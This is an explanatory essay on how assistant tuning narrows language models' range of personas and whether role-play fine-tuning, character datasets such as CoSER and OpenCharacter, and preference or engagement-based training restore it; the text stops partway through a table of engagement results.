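# Role-play fine-tunes and character platforms as attempts to restore persona range

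## What persona range is, and how assistant tuning narrows it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most people meet such models as assistants like ChatGPT or Claude, which answer in one recognisable manner, polite and even-tempered. The same models can also write as a sulking teenager or a ship's captain, and many people use them for this. Persona range is how many distinct characters a model can play convincingly and how much those characters differ. The range is wide, though hard to control, after the first stage of training, and it shrinks during the later stages that produce the assistant. Several groups now train models specifically to play characters. Whether this widens the range again depends partly on which aspect of it one measures.

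### Why a base model can imitate many speakers

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust a network until it predicts well the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token in an unfinished passage. Software draws one of these tokens, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process.

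People wrote most of that text, so predicting it well means predicting people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants. The next post in a forum quarrel likewise depends on its writer's temper and opinions.

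*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a developer can make a simple chatbot out of a base model with only a prompt. The prompt contains a preamble describing a helpful assistant, a few sample exchanges, and then the user's words, and the model continues the script. On this view, the assistant is a character that the model fills in from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interview transcripts in its training text.

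The character is also less settled than an actor's part. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot told to "think of an object" does not choose one. If the user asks for the answer at the end and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. Similarly, a base model maintains a distribution of characters compatible with the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model has no authentic voice underneath the roles.

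Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Let *c* be the conversation so far, *u* the next utterance, and *z* everything unstated about the speaker, such as mood, beliefs and goals. Then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

The formula describes drawing a speaker who might plausibly be talking here, then drawing what that speaker would say. When the context reveals little about the speaker, the second factor, the distribution over speakers, is broad, and the continuations vary about as much as people do. A longer sample of one person's talk concentrates the distribution on similar people, which is how a base model comes to play a particular person. Pretraining pushes the model toward this mixture because the loss is high whenever the model gives a low probability to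 something a person actually wrote. The match is exact only in the ideal limit of unlimited, representative text, and web text is neither unlimited nor representative.

Base models can play a wide range of characters, but not always well. Kang and colleagues note that these models sometimes wander off the subject and can lose track of a speaker's purposes over a long conversation. The models also have trouble playing someone whose knowledge is more limited than Wikipedia's.

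### From base model to assistant

Assistant tuning usually combines two kinds of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect conversations with good replies and train the model to predict those replies token by token. The task is the same as in pretraining, but the text is a small curated set in which one kind of speaker gives every answer.

Preference training uses comparisons in which people, or a judge model in their place, mark the better of two replies to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, on those judgements. They then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but trains the language model on the comparisons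 without a separate reward model.

In the notation above, Kang and colleagues describe assistant tuning as making the personality part of *z* nearly independent of *c*. The context still determines the topic of the conversation, but the speaker stays much the same. Marks and colleagues describe post-training (their word for these later stages) as selecting one character, the Assistant, from the repertoire and refining it. If post-training did only this, users should still be able to get the other characters by asking. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and the evidence on this point is mixed.

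### Default, steerability and diversity

The evidence is mixed partly because persona range covers three things that can vary independently. Default behaviour is what a model does when the prompt names no character or viewpoint. Steerability is whether it takes on a particular character or viewpoint when the prompt describes one. Population diversity is how much a set of characters differ from one another when one model plays them all.

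A model with a narrow default can still be steerable. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products to strangers but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can follow each character description closely and still produce characters who resemble one another, so good steerability doesn't guarantee diversity.

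Comparisons between released assistants and their base models mostly concern steerability. Kang and colleagues had the models in seven such pairs write the next human turn in real conversations. They scored how closely each set of generated texts matched a set of human ones, where 1 means indistinguishable. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and their tuned versions scored well below that.

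In one example from a travel-planning task, each simulated user had a private list of preferences, and the other party opened by asking how they were doing. The human participant and the base model both replied that they were fine, thanks. The tuned model immediately replied with the user's plans and preferences: a day in town and somewhere COVID-friendly with outdoor seating. Across model families, tuned models included three to seven times as many of their assigned preferences in each utterance as people did. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, since the tuned models received an instruction to simulate a user and the base models simply continued the dialogue. But most people use that kind of instruction when they want a character.

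*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested steerability with examples instead of instructions. A typical task supplies several survey answers from one person and asks for that person's next answer, so the model must rely on those answers rather than on what people usually say. Across 76 comparisons in three model families, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On ordinary capability tests, run the same way, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 cases and fell in only 2. Tuned models evidently can still learn from examples in the prompt, but they have more difficulty when the examples describe an unfamiliar individual.

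The loss of range also depends on the question. In *SimBench* (2025), Tiancheng Hu and colleagues measured how well 13 base models and their tuned versions reproduce the spread of human answers. Tuning improved the match on questions where people largely agree and worsened it where they disagree most, which is where persona range matters.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The researchers had three tuned models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activations. The main direction of variation ran from ghosts, bards and leviathans at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default Assistant near the consultants' end. Pushing the activations a little away from that end made the models more likely to take on a role completely, and pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical manner. Lu and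 colleagues found nearly identical directions in the base version of one of the models, Gemma 2, though they did so by feeding it text written by the tuned version. They conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its Assistant.

This fits the selection account fairly well because the other roles are still represented inside the network, but it does not establish how well the model performs them. Released assistants also differ from their base models in so many ways that no comparison of this kind can isolate which pressure narrows the range.

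### Default collapse and the loss of steerability

Dierking and colleagues therefore applied a single pressure and watched what happened. Their questions come from CDEval, a benchmark of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions fall along six dimensions of cultural value that go back to the work of Geert Hofstede:

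- acceptance of hierarchy or preference for equal standing
- individualism or collectivism
- avoidance or tolerance of uncertainty
- competitive achievement or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term orientation
- indulgence or restraint

For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each pole, for twelve runs per configuration. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and added DPO for GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF for Llama-3.1. They held out all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

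They measured three things as training went on. To measure the default, they used a prompt that named no viewpoint. To measure steerability, they described one pole in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model complied for both poles. To measure recognition, they described a pole and asked the model which of the two answers matched it, regardless of which it preferred. The results for Llama-3.1, averaged over the twelve runs, were as follows.

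| Llama-3.1, test questions | Default on the trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% (by construction) | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition only | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first column default collapse. Under SFT, it was nearly complete within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined more slowly, and was 27% after 48 updates and below 1% after 1,314. Both effects carried over almost unchanged to the work and family questions, so the models had learned a general leaning and not just a set of answers.

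In the DPO runs, the default collapsed almost completely at every training strength, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and dropped below 25% at the strongest. A developer can apparently give a model a firm default without putting other views out of reach, and the damage comes from training well past that point.

Disagreement among raters offered only limited protection. In the RLHF runs at the strongest setting, a reward model built from a 75/25 split of opinion moved the default to the majority side on 93% of questions, about the same as one built from unanimous opinion (92%). With a 55/45 split, it still did so on 70%.

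These numbers come from multiple-choice questions, and the effect was milder in free-text answers. Dierking and colleagues had a judge model rate those answers on a seven-point scale, where 7 means full compliance with the requested viewpoint and 4 means neutral. When the prompt asked for the pole opposite to the trained one, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. A model that almost never picked the opposing option could often still argue for it in its own words. Role-play is free text, so a steerability of 0.9% overstates the loss that someone talking to a character would notice.

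Steering usually failed because the model couldn't tell which answer the requested view called for. In the other cases, it picked out the right answer under the recognition prompt but didn't give it when steered. Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models only to match answers to described viewpoints, for both poles. Steerability came back along with recognition, as the last row of the table shows. The default mostly stayed where one-sided training had put it, except in the run trained toward short-term orientation, where it fell to 35%.

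This is impressive as a repair but weaker as an explanation. The recognition and steering prompts are worded much alike, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two similar tasks, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. When they repeated the experiment with political survey questions, one-sided training also raised recognition from 13% to 33% while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. If losing recognition were what destroys steerability, the two should not have moved in opposite directions.

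Dierking and colleagues also propose a different training objective, stance-distribution matching. The developer specifies how often each viewpoint should appear across the model's answers, and training maximises reward while keeping the frequencies close to that target. The researchers prove that the ideal solution changes how often each viewpoint appears but keeps the mix of answers within each viewpoint that ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the practical version, a judge model places sampled answers on the seven-point scale, and the trainer gives extra credit to under-represented stances.

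Two runs of this method each rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target spread on another. The rewarded pole rose to 97% of default answers in one run and 91% in the other. On the other dimension, divergence from the target (where zero is a perfect match) fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. The method is a remedy for default collapse, but whether it also protects steerability is untested.

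The set-up is deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues say that it does not describe deployed models, whose training mixes many aims and values. Not every run started from a base model, since GPT-4.1 mini had already been through assistant tuning. If anything, this makes the study more relevant to role-play, because the role-play models that Xiao and colleagues compare with their starting points also began as assistants. Their makers were further training models that had already narrowed.

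### Who trains models for role-play

Demand for such models is large. According to ChinaTalk's July 2026 article *Chinese Labs' Latest Product?*, a study by the model gateway OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that role-play accounted for more tokens on open models in 2025 than any other use, including programming.

Three groups supply persona range. Companion platforms offer conversation with characters as a product. Character.AI is the best known, and the Chinese company MiniMax, which runs Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, released a role-play model called M2-her in January 2026. Hobbyists fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and many role-players reach their models through SillyTavern, a free interface made for role-play. Academic labs publish methods and data. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*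 (2024), an early example, started from the role-play view of base models and generated practice dialogue from encyclopedia entries about thousands of characters.

Role-play training could plausibly restore range. Its data contain many speakers rather than the one in assistant data, and learning to tell what Alice would say from what the Cheshire Cat would say looks much like the recognition training that revived the collapsed Llama models. But some early role-play data came from prompting GPT-4, itself an assistant, and a commercial platform has reason to train toward whatever its users like best. Either could act as a one-sided signal. A role-play fine-tune might therefore recover the base model's breadth, or it might narrow again, around a new voice.

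## Supervised training on characters: the data and the objective

Role-play fine-tunes usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as assistants do, but the training replies come from many characters, each with a description. How much persona range this restores depends on who wrote the characters' lines and which model the trainers started from.

### One training example of each kind

*CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built a training set from 771 well-known books, including *Pride and Prejudice*. The table shows roughly how its method would turn Mr Darcy's first proposal into training data, next to an example from LIMA, a small collection of assistant conversations.

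| | Assistant tuning | Role-play SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | None, or a general request to be helpful | A character card for Elizabeth Bennet, her motives, a card for Darcy, and the setting in the parsonage at Hunsford |
| Conversation so far | A user asks whether brain cells can move | Darcy declares that he loves her against his better judgement |
| Reply to learn | An explanation of which cells migrate and when | Elizabeth's refusal, sometimes with her private thoughts and gestures |
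| Speaker in the next example | The same assistant | Darcy in the same scene, or someone from another book |

In both cases the model reads the whole text, but the trainers count only its errors on the reply, a method called loss masking. If Elizabeth speaks several times in the scene, they count errors on all her turns and use Darcy's only as context.

Let *d* be the card and the scene, *c* the dialogue so far, and *u* the character's next turn, with tokens *u₁*, *u₂* and so on. Over all examples *i*, training minimises

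$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(u_{i,t} \mid d_i, c_i, u_{i,<t})$$

where *θ* stands for the model's weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCharacter*, a separate project at Tencent, write down essentially this objective beside the one for training a model to play a single character. The two differ only in whether *d* changes from example to example. If it never changes, the model has no reason to read it.

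CoSER designed its training data to make the model use the character card. It turns every conversation into one sample per character, so Darcy's lines are context in Elizabeth's sample and the target in his. Minor characters with no card get samples too. The wording and layout of the instructions vary, and half the samples leave out the other characters' cards, the plot summary or the private thoughts. The model also learns to voice the surroundings (a crowd, a slamming door) and to predict who will speak next, which lets it run a scene with several characters.

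### Why many speakers should preserve variety

There is a good theoretical reason to expect this objective to preserve differences between characters. Fix one card and one moment in a conversation, and let *q* be the distribution of replies that the data's source would produce there. The expected loss is then

$$H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p_\theta)$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the replies, which training can't change. The second measures how far the model's distribution is from *q*, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. SFT therefore gives no bonus for the most agreeable reply. If the data contain curt characters and rambling ones, the model gets the lowest loss by being curt on some cards and rambling on others.

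The same arithmetic gives the strength of this pressure. Consider the best possible model that ignores the card and predicts each reply from the conversation alone. Its average loss exceeds that of a perfect model by

$$I(U; D \mid C) = H(U \mid C) - H(U \mid C, D)$$

This is the conditional mutual information between replies and cards, or how much the card helps predict the reply when the conversation is already known. Ignoring the cards raises a model's loss a lot when the characters in the data talk very differently from one another, but almost not at all when they sound alike. The number of characters in a dataset, which papers tend to emphasize, doesn't appear in the formula.

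The argument also assumes unlimited data, and the real datasets are thin. CoSER has 392,298 utterances for 17,966 characters, an average of about 22 each, and the leading characters have far more than that. There is usually exactly one reply for each card and moment, so the data don't show what else Elizabeth might have said. CoSER trained its models on these replies for eight epochs. A model can lower its training loss by concentrating probability on the recorded reply, which reduces the spread of replies that the theory predicts. The model also has to infer most of each character from similar ones. This helps it handle new cards but also pulls characters toward a common type.

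Authorship is a separate problem. Jane Austen's habits run through both Elizabeth and Darcy, but when the data includes hundreds of novelists, each one's habits stay tied to certain books. If a single language model (the teacher) writes the replies for 20,000 characters, its habits occur in every example, and no character card is paired with replies that lack them. Adding more such data doesn't help, because *q* is now the teacher's own distribution, and a perfect student would reproduce it, including any resemblance between the teacher's pirates and its librarians.

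### Who wrote the lines

The main academic datasets draw their characters from three sources. CoSER uses characters from novels. Ditto, the method in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (2024), uses people and fictional characters that the model learned about in pretraining. OpenCharacter and *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) use invented characters.

| Dataset | Characters | Dialogue | Writer of the cards | Writer of the replies |
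|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER | 17,966 | 29,798 conversations | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the books | Novelists for speech; novelists or Claude for thoughts and actions |
| Ditto | 3,902 | 7,086 conversations | Wikipedia and Wikidata editors | The model in training, Qwen-Chat |
| OpenCharacter | about 20,000 | 306,000 question-and-reply pairs | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct |
| RoleMRC | 10,200 | 37,900 instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, partly from hand-written seed answers |

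For CoSER, Wang and colleagues took the top 1,000 titles on a Goodreads list of best books and obtained the text of 771. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract plots, conversations and each character's experiences from the books, one chunk at a time. The model then matched aliases, so that "Lord Snow" and Jon Snow were treated as one character, and wrote a card for each character from the extracted material. A further pass added the setting of each conversation without revealing what happens next.

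The spoken lines always come from the book, but novelists often leave out thoughts and actions, and in those cases Claude inferred them from the context. A CoSER model therefore learns partly to imitate Claude's idea of what a character was thinking. Versions trained without the thoughts scored two to three points lower on CoSER's own 100-point test.

Training on human dialogue did change how the models talk. When Wang and colleagues gave them a personality questionnaire, the CoSER models tended to reply briefly or decline to answer, as a character in a novel might. The researchers had to add an instruction asking for honest, detailed responses before they could score the test. General-purpose models did not respond this way. Such brevity is unusual in a model derived from an assistant, and it suggests that training on novels replaced at least some of the assistant's manner.

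Ditto's training data contains no human dialogue. The method pairs up characters and has a chat model write questions that one of the pair could answer and the other could not. The model then reads a character's full encyclopedia entry and answers in that character's voice, which makes the task a kind of reading comprehension. Before training on the answers, the researchers delete the entry and leave only a line such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England," so the model has to learn to give the same answers from that line alone.

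This distills a model into itself. It can make the model use its stored knowledge of Edward III more readily, but the model could already write every target sentence when given enough help. Since the starting model is Qwen-Chat, the voice of Edward III is an assistant's impression of him. Quality also depends on the model's size. When human annotators checked 400 of the generated questions, those written by the larger versions of Qwen suited their characters far more often.

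OpenCharacter and RoleMRC both start from Persona Hub, a collection of one-sentence descriptions such as "A local business owner interested in economic trends". GPT-4o expands each description into a card with a personality and a history. This gives the researchers a practically unlimited supply of characters, who don't have to be famous enough to appear in Wikipedia.

For the dialogue, the OpenCharacter team reused questions that people and models had written for assistants, and assigned each to three random characters. This design is useful because the same question gets a different answer with each character card, so the card helps predict the answer.

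The researchers tried two ways of getting the answers, having a language model either rewrite an existing assistant reply in the character's voice or write a new one from the card. Their published example uses a question about brain cells from LIMA. The rewritten reply opens with "Ah, what a fascinating inquiry!" and keeps the original's account of migrating glial cells, including the citations. The new reply opens with "What a fascinating question!", mentions dusty tomes, and drops most of the detail. Both then explain the science in order, so they read like an assistant's answer with a character's mannerisms added. Every training example also comes with an instruction for the character to be "helpful and harmless", which a rude or useless character would contradict.

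RoleMRC adds limits on what characters know. Lu and colleagues described these limits in a section of each character's card, then searched 808,700 reading-comprehension questions for the ones closest to and furthest from the card. For Jessica Thompson, a resilient local business owner, the close question is about resilience and the distant one is about converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. In different versions of the data, characters answer, refuse because the question lies outside their experience, or try to answer anyway. GPT-4o rewrote hand-written answers and refusals in each character's style. The replies average 41 words, compared with 112 in the general assistant data that the team mixed in.

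Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions in RoleMRC resemble one another and that GPT-4o's biases may carry over into the models. The biases are probably the more serious problem for persona range, because varied instructions are easy to generate but a new prompt doesn't change GPT-4o's habits.

### How much the writer matters

Direct evidence is limited on whether novelists' dialogue trains a better role-playing model than synthetic dialogue. Wang and colleagues ran one controlled comparison for CoSER. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 200 scenes, using either the novelists' dialogue or dialogue that GPT-4o had written for the same scenes. A judge model rated the novelists' dialogue much higher, at 85.1 against 76.2. But on 100 new scenes, the two fine-tuned models scored about the same, at 55.3 and 54.7.

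The researchers take this as evidence that authentic dialogue trains better models. A gap of 0.6 points is too small to show that, since the full CoSER-8B model's score varied by more than a point between runs. The sample was also small. And because the score measures the quality of individual scenes, training on two hundred scenes from one teacher could make characters more alike without lowering it.

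The OpenCharacter experiments give clearer evidence, although Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to find the best way to construct training data. They had GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct answer the same questions for the same characters, and trained an 8B model on each set of answers. They evaluated the models on 200 personas from a separate benchmark, PersonaGym, with GPT-4o as judge. One of the benchmark's five scores rates, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well the model speaks the way the persona would.

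| Writer of the training replies | Writer's own score for speech | 8B base model after training | 8B Instruct model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.69 | 3.68 | 3.89 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 4.38 | 4.18 | 4.31 |

Before any role-play training, the 8B Instruct model scored 4.05. Training on GPT-4o's characters lowered its score, and training on the larger LLaMA's raised it. In both cases the student scored close to its teacher, and the base model trained on GPT-4o's replies scored almost the same as GPT-4o. This is what the argument about *q* predicts. However, a high score for speech need not mean a wide range, because the judge might also give a high score to a teacher that gives every character heavy mannerisms.

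In an experiment with Ditto, researchers trained Qwen-Chat models of four sizes, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, pairing each as a student with every model, including itself, as the teacher that wrote the training dialogue. Even with the weakest teacher, students learned to maintain a character's identity, and they did so better than the teacher's own dialogue. But a small student gained little knowledge about the character from a much larger teacher, because it could not recall facts it had never stored.

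The researchers conclude that a model learns role-play style easily but has difficulty acquiring knowledge. If so, the model probably also picks up its teacher model's tics easily along with the style, wanted or not.

### One model per character, or one model for all

Early projects avoided mixing speakers by training a separate model for each one. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained nine copies of LLaMA 7B to play nine characters, among them Beethoven, Cleopatra, Socrates and Lord Voldemort. GPT-3.5 used encyclopedia passages about each character to list scenes that could plausibly have taken place, then wrote them as scripts that included the character's private thoughts. Each model was trained only on its own character's data, about 1,600 scenes totaling some 750,000 words.

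This gives far more text per character than any of the later datasets. When asked about his parents, the trained Beethoven described a father who beat him for mistakes at the keyboard. Alpaca, an assistant built on the same LLaMA model but given only a description of Beethoven, said his father was encouraging and a great inspiration. Training on fewer than 100 extra scenes in which someone presses the character about things beyond his time was enough to make Beethoven respond with confusion to a request for Python code.

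Shao and colleagues also deliberately let the models overfit, because the text read better. This is tolerable for a model that plays a single fixed character, but adding a tenth character to the nine would take new scripts and another training run. Training a separate model for each character also does less to keep them distinct than it seems to, since GPT-3.5 wrote all nine sets of scripts and could have put the same habits into each.

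*Neeko* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the characters separate but shares most of the model among them. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix *W₀* and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices, so that the layer uses *W₀* + *BA*. Each character has its own part of *B* and *A*. A small gating network compares the user's request with the characters' descriptions and activates the matching part. It selected the correct part every time for characters it had trained on.

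Sharing one model among characters greatly reduces memory use and training time. Yu and colleagues found that nine separate Character-LLM-style models needed 108 GB of memory and 49 hours of training, while Neeko needed 14 GB and 2 hours. A single ordinary LoRA adapter for all the characters needed slightly less than Neeko.

To test a new character, they trained on eight of Character-LLM's nine and added the last one afterwards. "Expansion" trains a new strip on the new character's scenes and leaves the old ones alone. "Fusion" involves no further training and builds the newcomer as a weighted mixture of the existing strips:

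$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \sum_k w_k B_k A_k$$

A GPT-3.5 judge gave expansion an average of 5.62 and fusion 5.57. The single shared adapter, which was also trained on the new character, scored 5.48, and an ordinary LLaMA-2 chat model with a suitable prompt scored 5.53. These differences are small and come from one held-out character. Fusion is the only method tested on a character without training on it, and its adapter can only be a blend of eight others. Fusion scored lowest of the five methods on matching the way the character speaks.

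The later projects dropped the switches and let the card do the work. One model plays everyone, and the user can write a card for someone new. The results on unseen characters are as follows:

- Ditto: a judge had to pick the right character out of four from the dialogue alone, for 100 characters outside the training set. With the 72B model, it succeeded 54% of the time before training and 90% after.
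- CoSER: the 8B model beat its starting point by 4.4 points on books it had trained on and by 2.6 on other books. For the 70B model, the gains were 3.3 and 3.8.
- OpenCharacter: on the full PersonaGym benchmark, the average score rose from 4.45 for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to 4.52 after role-play training.
- RoleMRC: on interviews with Character-LLM's nine characters, the Llama model after SFT scored slightly below Meta's own Instruct version (6.43 against 6.52 on single questions), and the Qwen model scored above its Instruct counterpart (6.45 against 6.25).

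Ditto reports by far the largest gain, but the researchers had first removed the role-play training from Qwen-Chat, so the starting score is probably lower than the released model's would have been. The unseen characters in Ditto and CoSER were absent from the fine-tuning data, but they come from Wikipedia and a list of the world's favourite novels, so pretraining had very likely covered them already. Wang and colleagues credit pretraining when CoSER-70B, playing Lysa Arryn from *A Storm of Swords*, produces one of the character's best-known lines.

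OpenCharacter is the better test of how a model handles a newly invented character card, and the gain over an ordinary assistant there is slight and uneven. The training apparently taught the model to talk more like its characters (the speech score rose from 4.05 to 4.27) and to better avoid toxic content (4.58 to 4.78), but not to stay more consistent with their personas (4.54 to 4.51).

A single model trained on many character cards can generalise to new characters, which separate models for each character cannot do by design. Its advantage is modest where researchers have compared it with a competent instruction-following assistant. Much of the ability to play an unfamiliar character from a description seems to be present before role-play training starts.

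### The starting checkpoint

This makes the starting model important. The CoSER paper's abstract mentions only "LLaMA-3.1 models", but its training section specifies LLaMA 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant. Wang and colleagues also mixed in assistant data from Tulu 3, an open collection, to preserve general ability. The character data and the assistant data are about 100 million tokens each, so half of the fine-tuning data is assistant text.

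Those habits may show in its dialogue. *ACTOR* (2026) compares CoSER-8B with Qwen-2.5-Instruct 7B in a scene about the design of a dome. In the Qwen model's version, one character addresses himself by name, and then both characters describe nearly the same handshake. CoSER-8B avoids the repetition and raises a question about the dome's shape, but the conversation soon turns to general reassurance. One would expect that from a model derived from an assistant, but characters in novels reassure each other too, and this is a single scene the researchers chose as an illustration.

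Ditto also starts from a chat model, whereas Character-LLM, RoleMRC and the main version of Neeko start from base models. Yu and colleagues suspected that using a base model was a disadvantage. In their tests, the prompted LLaMA-2 chat model scored highest for matching the way characters speak, which they attribute to its use of emojis and stage directions. They suggest that chat models may make for more lifelike role-play. But the characters were figures such as Socrates and Julius Caesar, who never used emojis, so the judge appears to have rewarded a chat model's habit that would count against the model in a study of persona range.

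OpenCharacter (Wang et al.) has the only controlled comparison of base and Instruct checkpoints. It trained LLaMA-3-8B from each on six versions of its data. The Instruct checkpoint scored higher every time, by 0.02 to 0.16 on the five-point average. The gap was widest with the rewritten replies, the weakest data, and almost disappeared with the best. This suggests that a base model has to learn both to follow instructions and to play characters from the same examples, and does almost as well when the examples are good.

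Starting from the Instruct checkpoint raised scores for matching a persona's speech by 0.11 to 0.24 points. Changing the teacher model that wrote the replies from GPT-4o to LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, with the data otherwise alike, raised them more, by 0.23 to 0.50 points.

This doesn't show that assistant tuning does no harm to range, because PersonaGym scores each persona separately, and a model could do well while its 200 personas resembled one another. The base model in this experiment also soon came under assistant influence, because it learned from assistants' writing under an instruction to be helpful and harmless. RoleMRC has the same problem. Its models start from base checkpoints, but 40,000 of the 80,000 examples in their SFT stage come from a general instruction-following collection, and GPT-4o wrote the role-play dialogues in RoleMRC itself.

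None of these projects trained a base model on human-written dialogue alone. CoSER uses human-written dialogue but fine-tunes a model already trained as an assistant, while the projects that start from a base model train it on dialogue generated by an assistant model.

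## Preference training and what role-play rewards select for

SFT teaches a role-play model to write like the author of its training replies. Preference training favours replies that score well, which can weaken or reinforce the habits the model learned from that author. The method especially interests companion platforms because their users constantly react to replies during ordinary chat, and those reactions can serve as preference data. The effect on persona range depends on what the reward favours and how strongly the model is optimised for it.

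### How a small preference becomes a large one

RLHF and DPO pursue the same objective. For a given card and conversation, let *p₀(u)* be the starting model's probability of giving reply *u*, and let *r(u)* be the reward for that reply. Training looks for the distribution *p* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim p}[r(u)] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p_0)$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger *β* means a weaker penalty. The best possible *p* is

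$$p^*(u) = \frac{p_0(u)\, e^{\beta r(u)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) is short. The objective works out to (log *Z* − *D*)/*β*, where *D* is the divergence of *p* from *p\**. Training can't change *Z*, and *D* falls to zero only when *p* equals *p\**.

Suppose a model answers in a warm style half the time and a curt style the other half, and raters mildly prefer the warm replies, which score 0.2 higher. At *β* = 5, training multiplies the odds of warmth by *e*¹, about 2.7, and the split becomes 73/27. At *β* = 20, the same 0.2 difference multiplies the odds by *e*⁴, about 55, and the split becomes 98/2.

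GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. A model can therefore lose variety because its training worked as designed. They also point out that two replies with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio. A voice that assistant tuning has made rare will stay rare unless the reward specifically favours it.

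The effect of preference training on role-play depends heavily on whether the reward changes with the character card. Suppose that before training, a nurse is warm in 80% of her replies and a gruff sailor in 20%, and that the reward gap between the warm and gruff styles is 0.2 for both characters. The table shows the share of warm replies after training.

| | Before training | *β* = 5 | *β* = 20 |
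|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, if the reward favours warmth | 80% | 92% | 99.5% |
| Sailor, if the reward favours warmth | 20% | 40% | 93% |
| Sailor, if the reward favours curtness | 20% | 8% | 0.5% |

Rewarding warmth in every character leaves the nurse and the sailor almost alike at *β* = 20. Rewarding warmth in the nurse and curtness in the sailor makes them differ more than they did at the start. Preference training can therefore widen the differences between characters, although each character becomes more uniform.

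Some trainers drop the penalty, which amounts to an infinite *β*. The optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring replies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising average reward, with the penalty only holding it back.

### Rewarding engagement

Raters of assistants mostly look for helpful and harmless replies, but there is no agreed standard for rating role-play. One approach is to ask experts. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes two reward models for role-play. The first was trained on 4,873 expert comparisons of how well replies fit the character's identity and background, and the second on 4,600 comparisons of "attractiveness", which covers emotional expression, style and interactivity. A reply has to fit the character card to score well on the first, but the same engaging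 manner might score well on the second for every character.

Platforms can also infer preferences from what users do. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe early experiments at Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors and fictional characters. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. They trained small reward models on logged chats, using labels that cost nothing to collect. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking, or if the user did not regenerate it.

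The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. This is a milder intervention than retraining, but it still narrows the range of replies users see. If half of all candidates are warm and the reward model always scores warm ones higher, even slightly, users get a warm reply 94% of the time, because all four candidates are curt only one time in sixteen.

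In a thirty-day trial, each version of the reward was tested on a separate group of new users. The table gives the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Rate of regeneration | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
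| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

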